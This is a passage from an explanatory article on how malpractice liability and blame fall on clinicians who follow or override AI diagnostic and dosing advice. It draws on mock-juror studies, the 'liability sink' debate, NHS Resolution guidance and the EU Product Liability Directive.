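The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but people judged it more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The harsher judgment is partly reasonable, because a correct flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But participants knew the flag was correct, while radiologists at work also see false flags and don't know which ones are false. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, and says that those who learn about its errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

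The same team then tested whether reading a scan first without AI affects how much blame a radiologist gets. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

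A clinician-first arrangement may therefore protect a radiologist from blame even when it does not protect her patient, who was equally harmed in both versions. AJMC (2026) notes that it isn't known whether a double reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

These percentages don't measure a radiologist's chance of losing in court, because participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and have to agree on a verdict. The results also apply most directly to the United States, since judges rather than juries decide almost all negligence claims in England. Still, a radiologist can feel that disagreeing with a flag is risky without knowing how a trial would end.

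### Defensive agreement

Doctors practise defensively when they choose what will be easiest to justify later instead of what is best for the patient. Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 flagged brain scans that look normal to her, and 20 of them do contain a bleed. If she dismisses every flag, she misses 20 bleeds, each with a record that the software was right. She could avoid those mistakes by accepting every flag, but then 980 patients would wrongly appear to have a bleed, and some of them may be stroke patients who need t-PA and don't get it in time.

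If a radiologist accepts a false flag for a bleed, the delay in giving the stroke drug can leave the patient disabled. That harm is serious, but it may be harder to trace to her decision than a missed bleed, because the patient might never learn that the flag delayed the drug. She therefore has a personal reason to agree with flags she doubts. How strong that reason is depends on which mistakes lead to complaints, not on how often the flags are right.

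Fear of blame can make a radiologist accept doubtful alarms from the AI, but it can also make her rely too little on a negative result. In the Bernstein study, half the participants sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with the software gave the radiologist limited protection. A doctor worried about a lawsuit might order a second scan even when the AI's negative result was reliable.

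### Advice that departs from standard care

Legal scholars once expected that fear of liability would mainly make doctors reject AI advice. Nicholson Price and two colleagues argued in 2019 that negligence law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation would face more legal risk. The doctor might therefore reject unusual advice even when it was right for the patient.

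Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this idea on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

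| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.) All three groups judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated the doctor similarly for accepting or rejecting it. Following unusual advice therefore carried no clear penalty, which gives little support to Price's worry.

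The result for German doctors is less certain than the one for US adults. The doctors' ratings are consistent with a difference of up to 0.67 points in favour of accepting nonstandard advice, nearly as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so most decisions seemed fairly reasonable even though the patient had been harmed. The experiment used a single cancer case, and its doctors came from four academic hospitals.

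A doctor who knew these results would have a reason to follow AI advice that matches standard care, even for a patient who needed something else. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor would have to firmly believe the alternative was much better to overrule such advice. They suggest that liability can influence doctors through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, though they don't think doctors calculate how a court would react to each decision.

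These experiments show how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred. The effect on how much doctors rely on AI is inferred from that, because none of the experiments involved doctors treating patients under different liability rules. To test the effect directly, researchers could give clinicians a mix of right and wrong outputs, tell some that they would be held personally responsible for mistakes and others that the hospital or manufacturer would, and compare which outputs each group followed.

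### Whether the clinician should carry the responsibility

The General Medical Council says doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI (quoted in a summary of a report by HSJ, 2026). The case for this rule is that the doctor is often the only person who sees both the output and the patient. If she didn't have to answer for the decision, she might check the output only as a formality. The rule also gives patients someone to hold to account. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, said patients wanted AI to support clinicians instead of replacing them, and wanted clear accountability if things went wrong (Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*).

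Responsibility may give a doctor a reason to check, but it doesn't show her which outputs are wrong. The US radiologists who used the blood-clot software were all responsible for their reports, yet they differed widely in how often they rejected its flags, so they can't all have had the right level of confidence in it.

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors are being asked for superhuman calibration, because they must avoid relying on AI too much or too little, often without knowing how it reached its answer. Myers described a common complaint from doctors: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why." According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the three also point to research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than hospitals, AI companies or regulators.

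The Bolam test requires reasonable care, which is well short of superhuman, but doctors can't easily tell what a court would consider reasonable when there are so few cases. Patil and her colleagues propose mostly practical remedies. They want organisations to give doctors checklists for evaluating outputs, record what happens to patients, share the patterns with doctors, and let them practise in simulations. These measures could improve doctors' judgement as well as reduce their exposure to liability, which changing who pays compensation would not do by itself.

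Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the legal blame for software they don't control. They might face a claim for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice. The paper asks the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that manufacturers and suppliers pay when a defect causes harm.

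Medical Protection illustrates the problem with two invented cases. In the first, a GP's patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, the GP follows it, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the second, a radiologist is reassured when AI finds nothing on a chest X-ray, and misses a sign of lung cancer. Six months later the cancer has spread and can't be cured.

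The doctor is not clearly blameless in either case. The GP might have known that a stomach illness can strengthen the effect of warfarin, and the X-ray contained an abnormality that should have led to further tests. Medical Protection accepts that both the radiologist and the manufacturer should be liable in the X-ray case. Its examples are better evidence for sharing liability than for removing it from clinicians. The organisation has a financial interest in who is held liable, since it helps doctors meet the cost of claims.

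According to the paper, clearer liability would make doctors more likely to use AI and give developers a stronger reason to make it safe. More use would help patients only if doctors also recognised wrong outputs. A doctor who expected the manufacturer to pay for any error might check less carefully, although she would still answer to her regulator. A white paper that Medical Protection supported in 2025 suggested reducing the risk before the law changes by having AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. The GP would then see the blood results and a warning about the recent illness, and choose the dose herself.

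Phillips (2026), a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, is more cautious about strict liability in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. She argues that negligence law can divide blame according to what each party did. A court could hold a hospital responsible for deploying a tool badly and the manufacturer responsible for inaccurate claims about it. She thinks a hospital's procurement team surely owes some duty to assess and monitor the tools it buys, because doctors may not have the time or knowledge to do so. The drawback of negligence law is that nobody yet knows what standard the courts will apply.

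Courts consider professional guidance when they decide what a reasonable doctor would have done, so guidance could help set that standard. Vague guidance therefore leaves doctors uncertain about the law as well as the tool. If a regulator told doctors to investigate whenever an output contradicts their examination, a doctor who had done so would have a better defence, whether the output or the examination turned out to be right.

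Moving liability to manufacturers could also change the AI's outputs. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), an economic analysis, describes how developers might design both an AI's recommendations and the records it keeps with future claims in mind. For example, a company worried about missed cancers could set its software to flag more scans. Doctors would then get more false alarms and might start ignoring the flags. Chan finds no liability rule that works best in all circumstances. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

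### What has changed so far

The scope of the UK's National Commission included how to manage and distribute legal liability (Quarterly Medical Law Review, *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2026). At their second meeting, its members agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI (*National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*). According to Medical Protection, the Commission's final report recognised the risk of a liability sink and said that professionals shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, is now mainly responsible for that question and planned to consult on product liability in the second half of 2026.

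In September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on AI to accompany the Commission's report. The guidance confirms that NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover NHS care involving AI. The schemes apply even when staff use AI in unapproved ways, provided the staff are diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients as part of their job. They don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. The guidance also says that patients are "far more likely" to bring claims against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the developer.

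An NHS doctor may have less reason to worry about paying compensation herself than about her registration, which indemnity for a negligence claim doesn't protect. She still has to account for her decision. Doctors in private practice have to arrange their own indemnity or insurance.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to document reasons both for following an AI recommendation and for overriding one. This is more balanced than New Zealand's rule, under which overriding an output can require more explanation than following it. Organisations should also record which version of a tool was in use, which would help an investigator work out what the doctor saw.

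The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive, which, as Medical Protection explains, now expressly treats software, including standalone AI, as a product. If a patient would have excessive difficulty proving that complex software was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is at least probable. Suppliers can't use contracts to exclude this liability. That matters in Ireland, where the Medical Protection Society has complained that AI providers sometimes include clauses excluding their liability, and that draft national guidance on AI in healthcare didn't mention liability (Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026)).

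EU countries have to bring the directive into national law by December 2026, and Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December. The rest of the UK doesn't have to adopt it. If the same diagnostic software then harmed a patient in Belfast and another in Liverpool, perhaps only the Belfast patient would have a claim against the manufacturer. The directive makes it easier for patients to get compensation from manufacturers, but it doesn't excuse a doctor who should have noticed the software's error.

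Complaints to professional regulators about AI are still rare. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about eight doctors in 2025, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ. It investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the other six at an early stage. One of the two investigations had ended by July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one more by July 2026, and one of the five went to a full investigation.

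These figures don't show how often clinicians misjudge AI outputs, because a patient may never learn that AI played a part in a decision. Negligence claims can also take years to be made, so those from the recent growth in AI use may not have appeared yet. For now, clinicians who worry about blame have very few real cases they can use to judge whether following or overriding the software is riskier.
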